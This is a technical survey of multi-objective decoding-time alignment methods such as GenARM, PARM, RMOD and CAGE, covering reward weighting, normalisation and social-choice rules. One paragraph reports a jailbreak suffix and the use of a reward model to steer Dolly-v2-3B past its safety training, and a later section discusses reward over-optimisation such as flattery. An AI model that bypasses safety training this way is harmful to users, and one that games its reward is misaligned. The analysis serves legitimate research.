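P(y|x) = P_base(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/β) / Z(x)

If every token had its own reward, a program could apply the same rule at each step by adding the weighted reward divided by β to the token's logit. Suppose the reply to the student has again reached "Your argument is", and two reward models score the three possible tokens for warmth and bluntness. With β = 1, the rule gives these probabilities.

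| Token | Base model | Warmth reward | Bluntness reward | Weights 0.7 warm, 0.3 blunt | Weights 0.3 warm, 0.7 blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| promising | 66.5% | 2 | 0 | 70.7% | 36.9% |
| unfinished | 24.5% | 1 | 2 | 23.5% | 40.8% |
| wrong | 9.0% | 0 | 3 | 5.8% | 22.4% |

Halving β doubles the effect of both rewards, which raises the probability of "wrong" to 38.6% with the blunter weights. A developer can add a third trait by adding a third reward model.

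Ordinary reward models score finished replies, but guiding a model during decoding requires judging unfinished ones. "Your argument is not" could continue with "ready yet, but it is close" or with "worth reading", and a reward model for warmth was not trained to score text that stops at "not". The program therefore needs to predict how the reply will turn out.

The exact forecast averages exp(r/β), rather than the reward r itself, over all the ways the base model might finish the reply. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 1. Both average 1, but at β = 1 the exact rule multiplies the first opening's probability by 4.19 and the second's by 2.72. The first opening is worth more because the program will also steer the later tokens towards the better ending. Most practical methods use a simpler forecast.

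### Scoring fragments and looking ahead

ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores unfinished replies with an ordinary reward model anyway. It appends each of the most likely next tokens to the reply so far, scores the result, and adds that score, multiplied by a coefficient, to the base model's score for the token. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) tested ARGS with ten candidates per token on the Tulu 2 models and 805 general instructions. The default coefficient of 1.5 produced gibberish, so they lowered it to 0.4, the largest value that avoided the problem. They suspect the reward model's errors on unfinished replies caused this, especially in longer replies.

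Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, give the reward model more to go on. Their program has the base model continue each candidate for a few tokens, always taking the most probable one, and scores the longer text:

log P(text so far) + λ · reward(text so far + continuation)

In the researchers' tests on including required keywords, the program compared ten candidate tokens by drafting a 32-token continuation for each, so choosing one token could require drafting 320. The researchers acknowledge that this makes decoding slow.

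The experiment with several objectives used MPT-7B-Instruct and two reward models of 125 million parameters each. One was trained on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and the other on its harmlessness comparisons. Human raters judged the replies. HarmfulQ contains only malicious questions.

| Steering | Harmless, HarmfulQ | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF |
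|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 40% | 33% |
| Safety prompt | 63% | 43% | 60% |
| Harmlessness reward only | 100% | 57% | 23% |
| Both rewards, equal weights | 77% | 57% | 48% |
| Helpfulness reward only | 20% | 37% | 77% |
| One reward model trained on both sets | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Changing the weights shifted the replies between helpful and harmless, as intended. However, a single reward model trained on both kinds of comparison beat the equal blend on all three measures. Separately trained reward models may not combine well, a problem that later work addresses.

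Steering at every token also resisted a simple attack better than a safety prompt did. When Huang and colleagues added "Assistant: To do that," to the end of malicious questions, 20% of replies were harmless with the safety prompt and 73% with the harmlessness reward. But anyone with access to the token probabilities can steer the model toward harmful replies instead. Huang and colleagues used their harmlessness reward model to get past the safety training of Dolly-v2-3B in all four examples they tried.

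Scoring after every token is wasteful as well as inaccurate. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, score only at natural breaks. A language model is usually confident inside a phrase and less certain about how the next one begins, so their program ends a segment when the entropy of the next-token distribution passes a threshold. It then runs the reward model on the reply up to that point, and keeps the new segment with probability

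exp((reward − required reward)/β)

or always, if the reward meets the requirement. With their β of 0.7, a segment that falls short by 0.7 has a 37% chance of passing. The requirement rises as the reply gets longer, and the program redraws rejected segments. Because it treats every segment above the requirement alike, the text follows the ideal distribution only approximately, as happened with SCR when its bound was too low.

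They measured the cost of replies of up to 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model of the same size.

| Method | Base model runs per reply | Reward model runs per reply | Minutes per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 finished replies | 2,560 | 20 | 235 |
| ARGS | 128 | 5,120 | 239 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 | 76 |

GPT-4 rated the segment method 6.28 out of ten for helpfulness and safety, compared with 5.82 for ARGS and 5.26 for the unsteered model. But generating several replies at once is awkward because their segments end at different points. When Li and colleagues forced four replies to end their segments at the same points, the average reward on a Mistral model fell from 12.2 to 9.7.

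Xu and colleagues got the opposite ranking for speed, with ARGS taking 7.7 seconds for 128 tokens and Cascade Reward Sampling taking 87. They used ten candidates per token for ARGS, while the run counts above imply 40, but this explains only part of the difference between the two groups' results. The rest probably comes from how efficiently each group's code ran the reward model. The groups' quality results also differ. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 rated replies from Cascade Reward Sampling at least as good as those of a DPO model 79% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the method won 38% of the time against DPO and lost 54%. Li and colleagues downloaded their DPO model, while Xu and colleagues trained their own, so the quality of the baseline may account for much of the difference.

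### Learning a forecast

A value function estimates the average reward an unfinished text will earn once it is completed. One way to train it is to have the base model finish many fragments, score the results, and fit a network to predict those scores from the fragments alone. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal and colleagues, 2023) takes this general approach. The network replaces DeAL's drafted continuations with a single estimate, which saves time during generation. Xu and colleagues object to the extra stage of training it requires. The network's estimates are also specific to one base model, since another model would finish the same fragment differently.

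Li and colleagues argue that the program doesn't need a separate value function if it scores text only at natural breaks. At those points, the scores from their ordinary reward model correlated strongly with the scores of the finished replies. Their evidence comes from one 7B model and one dataset. It supports using the average reward as the forecast, which is a simplification, as the example of the two openings shows.

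### A reward model that predicts tokens

GenARM avoids forecasting by changing the form of the reward. Its reward model is itself a language model, π_r, and the reward for a reply is the log of the probability that π_r gives it:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁|x) + log π_r(y₂|x, y₁) + …

Every token therefore has its own term. Training is the same as in DPO, except that it leaves out the reference model.

This form costs nothing in generality, at least for whole replies. Given any reward r, the distribution proportional to exp(r) has a log probability equal to r minus a constant for the prompt, and that constant cancels when labellers compare two replies. For several objectives, the next-token rule is

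P ∝ P_base · π₁^(w₁/β) · … · πₙ^(wₙ/β)

where ∝ means that the program still has to rescale the result. This is a token-level product blend in which the frozen model has an exponent of one, so it can still favour an opening that leads to a disagreement between the reward models.

The rule can also make the wording more predictable. π_r starts as a copy of a language model, often the frozen model itself. If training left a copy of the frozen model unchanged and β were 1, the exponents would sum to two, which has the same effect as halving the temperature. MOD avoids this because its weights sum to one. Comparing GenARM with the base model at a lower temperature would show how much of the improvement comes from more predictable wording.

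The reward model and the frozen model each run once per token. In the main test, Xu and colleagues used a 7B Llama model and a reward model of the same size, both trained on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 judged the replies to 300 prompts.

| Method | Wins against DPO | Losses against DPO | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 70.7% | 7.7 |
| Transfer-Q, a look-ahead method | 31.0% | 63.6% | 130.5 |
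| Cascade Reward Sampling | 37.9% | 54.0% | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 45.1% | 7.3 |

GenARM roughly matched DPO without changing the frozen model. It could also use a 7B reward model to guide a 70B Tulu 2 model. This closed more than 70% of the gap between the 70B model and its DPO-trained version when their replies were compared with a 7B model's, and about half the gap (about 60% after a correction for length) when they were compared with GPT-4's.

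To test GenARM on two objectives, researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a set of 10,000 labelled pairs, and used both to guide Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 compared the guided model's replies to 500 prompts with those of the unguided model. GenARM's trade-off frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness was better than that of merged experts and similar to MORLHF's, and changing the weighting required no retraining. But the coefficients can't be read as shares of importance, because the one for harmlessness ran up to 5 and the one for helpfulness only up to 1. The researchers had also trained the two reward models with different settings. A developer who adds a new trait would have to find its scale by trial and error.

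### One reward model for every weighting

For each added objective, GenARM needs another reward model and another run per token. In *PARM*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also argue that separately trained reward models can conflict when their scores are added, as DeAL's results with an equal blend suggested. They instead train a single next-token reward model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as input.

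They do this by modifying LoRA, which freezes each large parameter matrix θ₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction. PARM puts a small square matrix between them:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s · B · M(w) · A

Here s is a fixed scale. One block of M is the same for every user, and a single linear layer computes the other block from the weights w. In the experiments, that second block had 16 entries for each matrix it adjusted. At every training step, the program draws random weights, uses them to set M, computes the preference loss on a batch of comparisons for each objective, and takes the weighted sum of the losses. At decoding time, it sets M once for the user and then runs one reward model and the frozen model for each token.

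Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, replaced the block that depends on the weights. They suspected that PARM mixes up what the objectives share with what distinguishes them. UniARM starts from a sentence about each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing", converts each sentence into a vector, and averages the vectors using the user's weights. Two small matrices turn this average into a scale γ and a shift η for the features h that all objectives share:

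new features = (1 + γ) · h + η

UniARM's training follows PARM's procedure with one addition. The program also scores each pair of replies on the weighted total of all the objectives, and UniARM learns to prefer the reply with the higher total. Without this addition, UniARM's results were somewhat lower but still above PARM's.

Both papers tested Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, varying the weights in steps of 0.1, and scored helpfulness and harmlessness with two public reward models. Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that a method's frontier matches or beats, measured from a fixed poor outcome. The weighted reward is the average of w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ over all the weightings tested.

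| Method | Hypervolume, Lin | Weighted reward, Lin | Hypervolume, Xie | Weighted reward, Xie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | – | – | 129.2 | 3.58 |

The methods rank in the same order by hypervolume in both sets of runs, which makes the improvement from GenARM to PARM fairly credible. The weighted rewards are less reliable, because GenARM's score differs by 0.98 between the two papers, more than UniARM's lead of 0.83 over PARM. Xie and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens and Lin and colleagues to 1,024, which may partly explain the difference.

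Both papers use the weighted reward to measure how well the text matches the user's preferences, but a model that doesn't use the weights could still do well by scoring high on both objectives. Lin and colleagues' claim of a 224% improvement over GenARM also depends on where zero falls on the reward models' scales. Their plots are better evidence of control, because they show PARM's results spread more evenly along the frontier than GenARM's, which clustered in a few places.

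The advantage held when a small reward model guided a larger frozen one. With a 7B reward model guiding Alpaca-65B, PARM's hypervolume was 121.7 and GenARM's was 114.8. In the later paper, UniARM reached 131.8 against PARM's 120.9. Lin and colleagues also trained a 1.1B reward model on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour and used it to guide LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. In that test, PARM's hypervolume was 82.1, nearly twice GenARM's 44.4.

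Using one reward model instead of several saves more time when the reward models are larger. In that last experiment, PARM took 39.0 seconds to write 512 tokens and GenARM took 48.4. The gap was small because the frozen model accounted for most of the computation. When Xie and colleagues used 7B reward models to guide a 13B Tulu 2 model on the same three objectives, PARM and UniARM each took 8.7 seconds for 128 tokens and GenARM took 18.6. UniARM's hypervolume in that test was 125.6, only about 5% above PARM's.

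Individual replies show how imprecise the control can be. When Lin and colleagues asked PARM for help with insurance fraud, its reply at equal weights offered steps to "reduce the risk of getting caught", the first of which was to make sure that all claims were accurate. They count this as both helpful and harmless, though it reads more like the opening of one reply attached to the advice of another. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, reducing the weight on helpfulness from 1.0 to 0.9 raised PARM's helpfulness score from 4.6 to 7.7. UniARM avoided this reversal, but it wrote identical text at both settings.

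### Personal preferences and described traits

PAD (personalised alignment at decoding time), published by Chen, Zhang and colleagues in 2025, comes closest to working with personas. Like GenARM, it guides the model with a reward for each token. Lin and colleagues distinguish it from their own method because it aims to fit a person's preferences rather than manage the trade-off between set objectives. For example, a student might describe the supervisor they want without knowing how to express this as 0.7 warmth and 0.3 bluntness.

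UniARM's written descriptions could in principle serve a similar purpose, since a developer could describe a trait that was absent from training. But Xie and colleagues tested only the three objectives they had trained on. They also take each description's vectors from the model's embedding layer, before the network has processed the words in context, so the vectors may not capture much of the meaning of a sentence about an unfamiliar persona.

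Reward-guided methods also push each reward as high as the weights and the base model allow. This suits objectives that should be maximized, but not traits that a user wants at a particular level. A developer could instead give the highest reward to the requested level. For example, if a judge rates bluntness from one to five and the student wants a three, the reward could be −(rating − 3)². The reward model would then have to learn from comparisons in which the reply closer to a three wins. Supporting a different level would require new comparisons or a reward model that takes the level as an input.

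### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Steering favors text with high scores, including text that the reward model scores too high. For example, a reward model for warmth may have learned to reward compliments from data that had no replies with too many of them. As the steering gets stronger, the score can keep rising after the replies have stopped improving.

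The base probability limits this because the rule multiplies by it. Suppose a nonsensical token has a base probability of one in a million and a sensible one has 10%. To make them equally likely, the nonsensical token needs a weighted reward 11.5β higher. This margin is large at β = 1, but only 1.15 at β = 0.1, the value Xie and colleagues used for the 13B model. A next-token reward model would produce a margin of 1.15 by favouring the nonsensical token by a factor of just over three.

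Restricting the choice to the base model's most likely tokens gives some further protection, but ARGS still produced gibberish when choosing from only ten candidates at a time. Neither safeguard helps with errors to which the base model assigns a high probability. Fluent flattery about a weak essay is one such error, so if the reward model scores flattery too highly, the base model will do little to prevent it.

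Li and colleagues scored Mistral-7B-Instruct's replies with the reward model that had steered them and with two other judges, which helps show whether the higher rewards meant better replies.

| Method | Steering reward model | GPT-4, out of ten | Claude 3, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.05 | 7.05 | 7.89 |
| Best of 20 finished replies | 7.61 | 7.45 | 7.79 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 7.57 | 7.92 |
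| Cascade Reward Sampling | 12.49 | 7.65 | 8.05 |

Picking the best of 20 replies raised the reward by half, but Claude 3 rated the results slightly lower than the unsteered ones. Moving from ARGS to Cascade Reward Sampling raised the reward by another 3.6 points but GPT-4's rating by only 0.08. Most of the extra reward made no difference that the other judges could detect, though the replies did not get worse. Li and colleagues acknowledge the risk and point out that a developer can replace a faulty reward model without retraining the language model.

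The results for PARM and UniARM need the same caution, because hypervolume and weighted reward are both calculated from reward model scores. Xie and colleagues also report using public reward models both to label UniARM's training pairs and to score its replies. Some of UniARM's lead may therefore come from learning what those models reward, including their mistakes. A separate judge or human readers would have to check how much of the lead is real.

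## Choosing the weights when objectives or people conflict

A student who asks for equal parts warmth and bluntness probably expects the two to count equally. Equal weights achieve this only if the two rewards vary by similar amounts, and reward scores have no natural unit. One developer's bluntness model may score replies out of 10 and another's out of 100. The table shows the equally weighted average of the two scores for three of the replies that judges rated earlier.

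| Reply | Warmth, out of 10 | Bluntness, out of 10 | Average | Bluntness, out of 100 | Average | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gentle | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 20 | 14.5 | −0.10 |
| balanced | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 60 | 33.5 | 0.19 |
| harsh | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 90 | 46.5 | −0.09 |

The balanced reply wins when bluntness is rated out of 10, but the harsh reply wins when the same ratings are expressed out of 100, because the change of scale has the same effect as giving bluntness ten elevenths of the weight. Normalising fixes this by subtracting each reward's mean over the candidates and dividing by its standard deviation. Warmth has a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 2.49, so the gentle reply's 9 becomes 1.07. Both bluntness scales give the same normalised scores, and the balanced reply wins on either scale.

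Normalising doesn't help when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. If the developer adds a reward for encouragement that always matches the one for warmth, equal weights on all three rewards effectively count warmth twice. The normalised averages become 0.29 for the gentle reply, 0.22 for the balanced one and −0.50 for the harsh one, so the gentle reply wins, although the student never asked for more warmth.

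A confident source can also outweigh the others, even when every source supplies probabilities. Suppose the kindly supervisor gives "Sorry" 99% and "Well" 1% for the next word, while the curt one gives them 40% and 60%. A product blend with equal weights gives "Sorry" 89%, so the curt supervisor's mild preference for "Well" has little effect. A mixture with the same weights gives "Sorry" 69.5%, because no source can contribute more than its weight.

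### Normalising scores and comparing candidates

In *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026), a 3B Qwen2.5 model drafts seven candidates for the next step of a reply. Three adapters on a 7B Qwen2.5 model, trained with DPO for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then score each candidate by its log density ratio per token. *Swiss-Knife* normalises each adapter's scores over the seven candidates and adds them up using the user's weights.

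They prove that without normalisation, an adapter's influence is proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. In their runs, the typical standard deviation was 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. With equal weights and unnormalised scores, harmlessness would have about 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%.

The candidates next play a five-round tournament. The probability that candidate i beats candidate j is

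Φ((s_i − s_j) / √(u_i² + u_j²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, s is a candidate's combined score, which also includes its probability under the drafting model, and u is the adapters' uncertainty about it. The program updates the candidates' ratings after each match, as in chess, and draws the next step at random, favouring candidates with high ratings and scores. A tournament limits the damage from one extremely high score, because winning by a huge margin earns little more than winning comfortably. But it starts after the program has combined the objectives, so it can't correct their relative influence. The uncertainty estimates also seem to work only as general damping, because shuffling them among the candidates made no clear difference to the results.

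The main test used seven sets of weights on 120 prompts. Qwen2.5-32B scored each reply from zero to one on quality, safety and honesty. The researchers then took the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is low.

| Method | Quality | Safety | Honesty | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss-Knife | 0.800 | 0.964 | 0.677 | 0.797 |
| Frozen model, no steering | 0.696 | 0.975 | 0.651 | 0.750 |
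| Best of several replies | 0.674 | 0.977 | 0.651 | 0.742 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.602 | 0.708 |
| ARGS | 0.607 | 0.972 | 0.586 | 0.685 |
| MOD | 0.348 | 0.991 | 0.410 | 0.474 |

Every other steering method made the frozen model worse, so the headline comparison of 0.797 with 0.750 is between Swiss-Knife and no steering. MOD refused two thirds of the prompts, which suggests that its harmlessness expert dominated its output.

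The harmonic mean measures whether replies are good on all objectives, not whether they follow the weights. Swiss-Knife's replies followed the weights poorly, with a correlation of only 0.21 between an objective's weight and its score, which was not statistically significant. The honesty score was lowest, at 0.649, when honesty had all the weight, and reached 0.694 when honesty had none and the other two objectives shared the weight equally. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the weights fine-tune the result rather than switch between styles.

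Turning off normalisation on half the prompts cut the harmonic mean from 0.741 to 0.524. Honesty fell by 0.246 and quality by 0.196, while safety barely changed, as expected from the unequal spreads. However, the researchers also removed the step that keeps the tournament ratings on the same scale as the adapters' scores, so the unequal spreads may not explain the whole drop. The method is also slow, generating 2.1 tokens per second compared with 24.5 for the frozen model and 8.1 for MOD.

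Normalising over a few candidates can exaggerate trivial differences. If all seven are almost equally honest, dividing their honesty scores by a tiny standard deviation gives honesty as much influence at that step as an objective on which the candidates differ widely.

### Protecting the weakest objective

A developer may not know the right weights, or may want a guarantee that no objective does badly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, replace the user's weights with the least favourable ones. Their method, RMOD, solves

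maximise over P, minimise over w: λ · (w₁V₁ + … + wₙVₙ) − KL(P ‖ P_ref)

V_i is the average final reward that a value function predicts for objective i. The weights act as an opponent that puts pressure on whichever objective is doing worst, and the text distribution P has to do well anyway. Once P is in its best form for given weights, which is the usual closed form, only the weights remain to be found. The program works as follows:

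1. The frozen model drafts 16 blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. One value function per objective predicts the final reward for each block.
3. Starting from equal weights, the program repeatedly adjusts them to make the blocks as a group look as poor as possible.
4. It keeps the block with the highest weighted value and starts again.

A small λ keeps the weights nearly equal, while a large one puts almost everything on the worst objective.

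The researchers tested RMOD with Gemma-2-2B on the helpfulness and harmlessness prompts of HH-RLHF. GPT-4o scored each quality separately, and a reply won if its lower score beat the lower score of the unsteered model's reply. RMOD won 59.1% of comparisons, and the same method with fixed equal weights won 57.6%. The 1.5-point gap could easily be chance, since it is roughly one standard error with about a thousand test prompts. The gains were larger when reward models scored the replies, with worst-case win rates up to 20% above the baselines'. With five objectives on another data set, equal weights improved the other objectives but reduced safety, and RMOD avoided this. As the number of objectives rose to ten, both methods did worse, though RMOD stayed ahead.

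Finding the weights adds less than 5% to the generation time, but drafting 16 blocks makes generation take about ten times as long as usual. After Son and colleagues fine-tuned the model on RMOD's replies, it had a win rate of 57.9% and generated text at ordinary speed.

Protecting the worst objective depends even more on comparable scores than averaging does. Of the three replies to the student, the balanced one has the highest minimum score, at 6. If 10 is added to every bluntness score, the averages keep their order, but the gentle reply becomes (9, 12) and now has the highest minimum. RMOD would keep favouring a reward model whose scores simply run low, because its objective would always look neglected.

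### Adjusting the weights during generation

*MATO* applies the same idea more gently, by starting from the user's weights. As in Context Steering, the signal for each preference is the change that its prompt makes to a token's log probability. The program adds up these changes over the text so far to get a running total R. Before each new token, it sets the weights to

w_k = w_k(user) · exp(−R_k/τ) / sum of the same expression over all preferences

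A preference gains weight when its total falls behind. Suppose a student asked for 0.9 warmth and 0.1 bluntness, τ is 1, and the total for warmth is now 3 higher than the total for bluntness. The weights become 0.31 for warmth and 0.69 for bluntness, so bluntness has more influence until the gap narrows. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the request.

The program then uses these weights to form the product blend of the prompted distributions, and multiplies that blend by the distribution from a single prompt that lists every preference and its original weight. It applies eighty more updates to strengthen the combined signal before drawing the token.

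The main test paired 945 questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o scored how well the responses met each preference, from one to five. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest of the four scores averaged 3.22 for MATO, 2.96 for a single prompt listing all the preferences and 3.10 for the best rival method. The average scores were closer, at 4.08, 3.97 and 4.03. Changing the weights during generation explains only part of MATO's advantage. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, fixing the weights at the user's values reduced the lowest score from 1.87 to 1.80 and the average from 2.99 to 2.88.

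The formula could also weaken the influence of the user's weights in a long reply, because the totals keep growing while the weights contribute a fixed amount. In the example, a gap of 2.2 between the totals is enough to cancel a 0.9 to 0.1 preference against bluntness. The prompt that states the original weights partly counteracts this, and MATO's results did change with the requested weights in the comparison of humour with helpfulness.

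### A game among the objectives

In economics, a common agency is a situation in which several parties each offer incentives to one agent, such as several firms that pay the same salesperson. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, treat the objectives as the parties and the language model as the agent. Their method, CAGE, lets objective j make an offer y_j for each candidate token, between zero and w_j · q_j, where w_j is the user's weight and q_j the token's reward. The model responds with

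P(x) ∝ P_base(x) · exp((y₁(x) + … + yₙ(x))/τ)

If every offer were at its maximum, this would be ordinary reward-guided decoding. But each objective's payoff is the average of w_j · q_j − y_j over the tokens the model chooses. A higher offer makes a favoured token more likely but reduces what the objective gains when that token is chosen, and an objective can offer less when another is already promoting the same token. At each step, the program takes the 50 most likely tokens. It then finds each objective's best offers while holding the others' fixed, and repeats this search until the offers converge.

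The researchers prove that the resulting distribution is unique, and that it maximises the user's weighted sum of rewards minus penalties for moving away from the base model. The game's outcome therefore still maximises a single sum, which is what they object to in other methods. The game also doesn't solve the problem of units, because multiplying one reward by ten still multiplies its part of the sum by ten.

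On the safety task with Alpaca-7B, CAGE had a hypervolume of 261.3, against 114.1 for MOD, 110.7 for GenARM and 102.6 for PARM. Its average weighted reward was 0.795, compared with 0.513 for MOD. The paper claims improvements of more than 200% and 150%, but the gains over MOD are 129% and 55%. The order of the baselines is also suspicious. Lin and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both found PARM ahead of GenARM and GenARM ahead of MOD with the same base model and data set, the reverse of the order here. If the baselines ran below their best, the size of CAGE's lead is unreliable.

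The lead was smaller in other settings. With Alpaca-65B, the hypervolume was 36% higher than GenARM's. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and three objectives, the hypervolume was 7.26 compared with 7.17, and the weighted reward was 0.723 compared with 0.684. The gains there came mainly from trade-offs involving helpfulness.

### Inferring weights from a person's choices

All of these methods except RMOD require the user to supply weights, but people often can't describe their preferences accurately. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights from which reply the user preferred in each of 50 to 100 pairs. This resembles the search for settings that match an individual player, but uses preferences instead of actions.

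Drift starts with about 40 attributes, such as "emotional" or "concise", each with its own prompt. For every reply, a small language model computes how much the attribute's prompt changes the reply's log probability compared with a plain prompt. The program subtracts the figure for the rejected reply from the figure for the preferred one and adds up the results over all pairs, which gives one total d_i per attribute. The weights are

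p_i = d_i / √(d₁² + … + dₙ²)

If the student's choices gave totals of 30 for warmth and 40 for bluntness, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.8, scaled so that their squares, rather than the weights themselves, sum to one. During decoding, the program keeps the seven attributes with the largest absolute weights, multiplies each one's change in logits by its weight, and adds the results to the large model's logits. Adding a new pair only requires updating the totals.

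The weights can be easier to interpret than MPG's weights for INFJ. For example, one real user, who used language models only for language learning, had average preferences of 1.46 for "concise" and −1.19 for "old-fashioned".

Drift doesn't normalise, however, so differences in scale count twice. An attribute whose prompt shifts probabilities strongly gets a larger total and thus a larger weight, which then multiplies a larger change in logits. Two overlapping attributes also each get full credit for the same preference. Logistic regression could divide the credit between them, but when Kim and colleagues tried it, the results were unstable and less accurate with few examples, so Drift's cruder estimate may be better when data is this limited.

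The researchers tested the generated text on synthetic personas whose preferences GPT-4 had labelled, with 100 examples for each persona. The table gives win rates against the same model without steering, as judged by a reward model trained on each persona's full data and by a GPT judge.

| Method, Llama-8B | Reward model | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Best of ten replies | 0.53 | 0.54 |
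| Drift | 0.61 | 0.63 |

Drift's figures were nearly the same with Gemma-9B. There is less evidence from real people. The researchers tested Drift on six users from PRISM, a public collection of human preferences, each with more than 50 comparisons. For one user, Drift predicted about 70% of the remaining choices from 50 examples, more than a conventional reward model predicted from 500. But nobody asked these users to rate the new replies, so the experiment shows that Drift can predict their choices but not whether they liked the text it produced.

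### When the sources are people

One person can decide how much warmth to trade for bluntness. When the sources represent different people, setting the weights also means deciding how much each person's view counts.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) adds a pool of smaller language models to a large general-purpose one. Each small model learns from texts that represent one community, defined in the experiments mainly by political perspective or culture. How the models work together depends on the kind of pluralism a developer wants. A developer can add a model for a new community without changing the rest, and doesn't need access to the large model's parameters. According to the paper, a few 7B models add little overhead to a system with hundreds of billions of parameters.

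Representative texts may be hard to collect, and people who belong to several communities are also hard to represent, as *Modular Pluralism* acknowledges. A religious student from an immigrant family may hold views that appear in neither the religious model nor the immigrant one, in which case no weighting of the two would represent her.

Even with an accurate model of every person, the developer has to choose a rule for combining the models. Suppose five students wrote an essay together and will receive one set of comments. Three prefer warmth and two prefer bluntness, and each student scores four versions of the comments out of ten.

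| Comments | Each of the three | Each of the two | Average score | Lowest score | Product of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warm | 10 | 1 | 6.4 | 1 | 1,000 |
| mostly warm | 7 | 5 | 6.2 | 5 | 8,575 |
| even | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 7,776 |
| blunt | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 | 100 |

Maximising the average score selects the warm version and leaves two students with scores near zero. Maximising the lowest score selects the even version, and would do so even if ninety students preferred warmth and two preferred bluntness. Maximising the product of the scores, which economists call Nash welfare, selects the mostly warm version. This rule gives the majority weight in proportion to its size but penalises any score close to zero.

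These rules match three of the earlier blending rules. If a student's score for a text is the text's probability under that student's model, the mixture ranks texts by their average score, the product blend by the product of their scores, and Dekoninck and colleagues' intersection by their lowest score. The product also has an advantage when people use the scale differently. If one student multiplied all her scores by ten, every product would grow tenfold and the choice would stay the same, but the choice could change under either of the other rules.

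### Fairness token by token

In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) apply these rules while a model generates text. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion, and treat the probability that model gives a text as the person's satisfaction with the text.

Their first method produces a lottery over texts. It lists every possible text in a tree of token choices, finds the probabilities that maximise the product of everyone's expected satisfaction, and computes the next-token probabilities that produce this lottery. This lottery is in the core, which means that no group could do better with its proportional share of the probability. In the example, two of the five students have a 40% share. They could use it to get blunt comments 40% of the time, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 points to each.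 Always choosing the warm version would give them only 1 point each, so they would have grounds to object. The mostly warm version gives them 5.

The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so Blair and Larson tested the lottery only on an artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps. No group could improve on the lottery in this test, whereas groups could improve greatly on the outcome of a rule that maximised total satisfaction. For longer texts, they suggest choosing among blocks of tokens. The guarantee then holds relative to the blocks on offer, which may leave out the statement everybody would have liked best.

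Their second method writes one statement and tries to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. Choosing each token greedily for this goal leads to hedging, because when every informative word displeases somebody, the safest next token is an uninformative one. To avoid this, one version looks four tokens ahead before each choice, and another uses beam search to keep the four most promising partial statements at each step.

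They tested this on three public issues, using Llama 3.1 8B both to write the statements and to play the participants. The comparison included the Habermas Machine, which writes complete statements and then chooses among them through a voting procedure. Each statement's score was its perplexity under the model of the participant it suited least, so lower is better.

| Method | Worst participant's perplexity |
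|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Four-token lookahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with prompted Llama | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

This comparison favours the search methods, because they were scored on the same measure they optimised. The original Habermas Machine used a different language model, so its wording would be less predictable to Llama. Low perplexity can come from bland phrasing. The measure is also only weakly linked to real opinion. When the researchers compared a model's probabilities with ratings that 42 people gave to statements about abortion, the correlation was positive but "still somewhat low", though it rose when the model was given more of each person's written opinion.

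### A compromise that pleases nobody

In cases like these, blending can produce a vague compromise. Suppose the only options for the five students are warm comments, which two of them score at zero, blunt comments, which the other three score at zero, and a vague paragraph, which all five score at 3. A rule that protects the worst-off student would select the vague paragraph. A product blend of the two camps' models could easily produce similarly vague text, like "a great guy" in Chan and colleagues' experiment.

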